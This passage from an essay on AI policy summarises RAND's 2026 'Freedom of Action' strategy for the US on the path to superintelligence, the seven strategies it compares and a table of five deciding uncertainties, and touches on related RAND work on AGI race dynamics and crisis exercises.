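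### RAND's strategy of keeping options open

RAND's 2026 paper *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* tries to plan without settling these questions. It recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States spends money now so that it can choose later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes its four parts:

- **People and AI:** Invest in AI safety, preserve people's ability to make decisions, and prepare society for disruption.
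- **Monitoring:** Learn what the most advanced AI can do at home and abroad, track the computing power behind it, and develop ways to verify international agreements.
- **National security:** Overhaul agencies so that they can use AI and cope with its effects.
- **Response:** Inform decision-makers, teach people about AI, and write emergency plans before a crisis.

RAND's paper also compares seven strategies. The United States could seek dominance, develop superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China, or coordinate informally and prepare for accidents. It could seek a verified global halt, or stop its own most advanced work and threaten to destroy foreign programs. It could rely on markets to make AI safe. If everything else failed, it could build settlements where some people might survive.

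The best choice depends on five uncertainties, which Clark lists and this table paraphrases:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defenses | The case for acceleration is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying AI is more attractive | Restrain development or protect people in other ways |
| Can countries cooperate to hold back? | Cooperative limits are possible | Limits require coercion |
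| Can one country gain a decisive lead and keep it? | The United States might sensibly act alone | No country can dictate terms |
| Can governments suppress AI programs? | Deterrence can work | Some developers can press ahead while others hold back |

The first two questions roughly match the grid's two distinctions, speed and control. The other three concern what states can do to each other, which forecasts of AI's effects tend to leave out. A forecaster could give each question a probability and update it in the same way.

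The strategy has an obvious appeal for anyone who can't choose between the views, since most of its parts would be useful on either. Clark thinks that current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies building the engine.)

However, some options conflict. A country that openly prepares to dominate will find it harder to persuade rivals to accept a joint project or a halt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) address part of this problem in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND. They argue that belief in a lasting advantage for the first state to reach AGI drives a dangerous race. They want to make the AI industry more resilient so that countries have less reason to fight over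 it.

People also disagree about when an option is about to expire. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that when participants in RAND exercises faced imagined crises on the way to AGI, the responses they recommended depended on how much time they thought they had and on what they meant by AGI. Two officials could therefore support "Freedom of Action" and still disagree about what to do this month.

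Some options take a long time to create. A global halt isn't a real option until inspectors can tell whether a country is complying. Christiano estimates that fixing the leading companies' security would take at least several months and possibly a year. If dangerous models could arrive within that time, a government that wants to be able to hold them back has to start preparing before it sees the sign that would justify holding them back.
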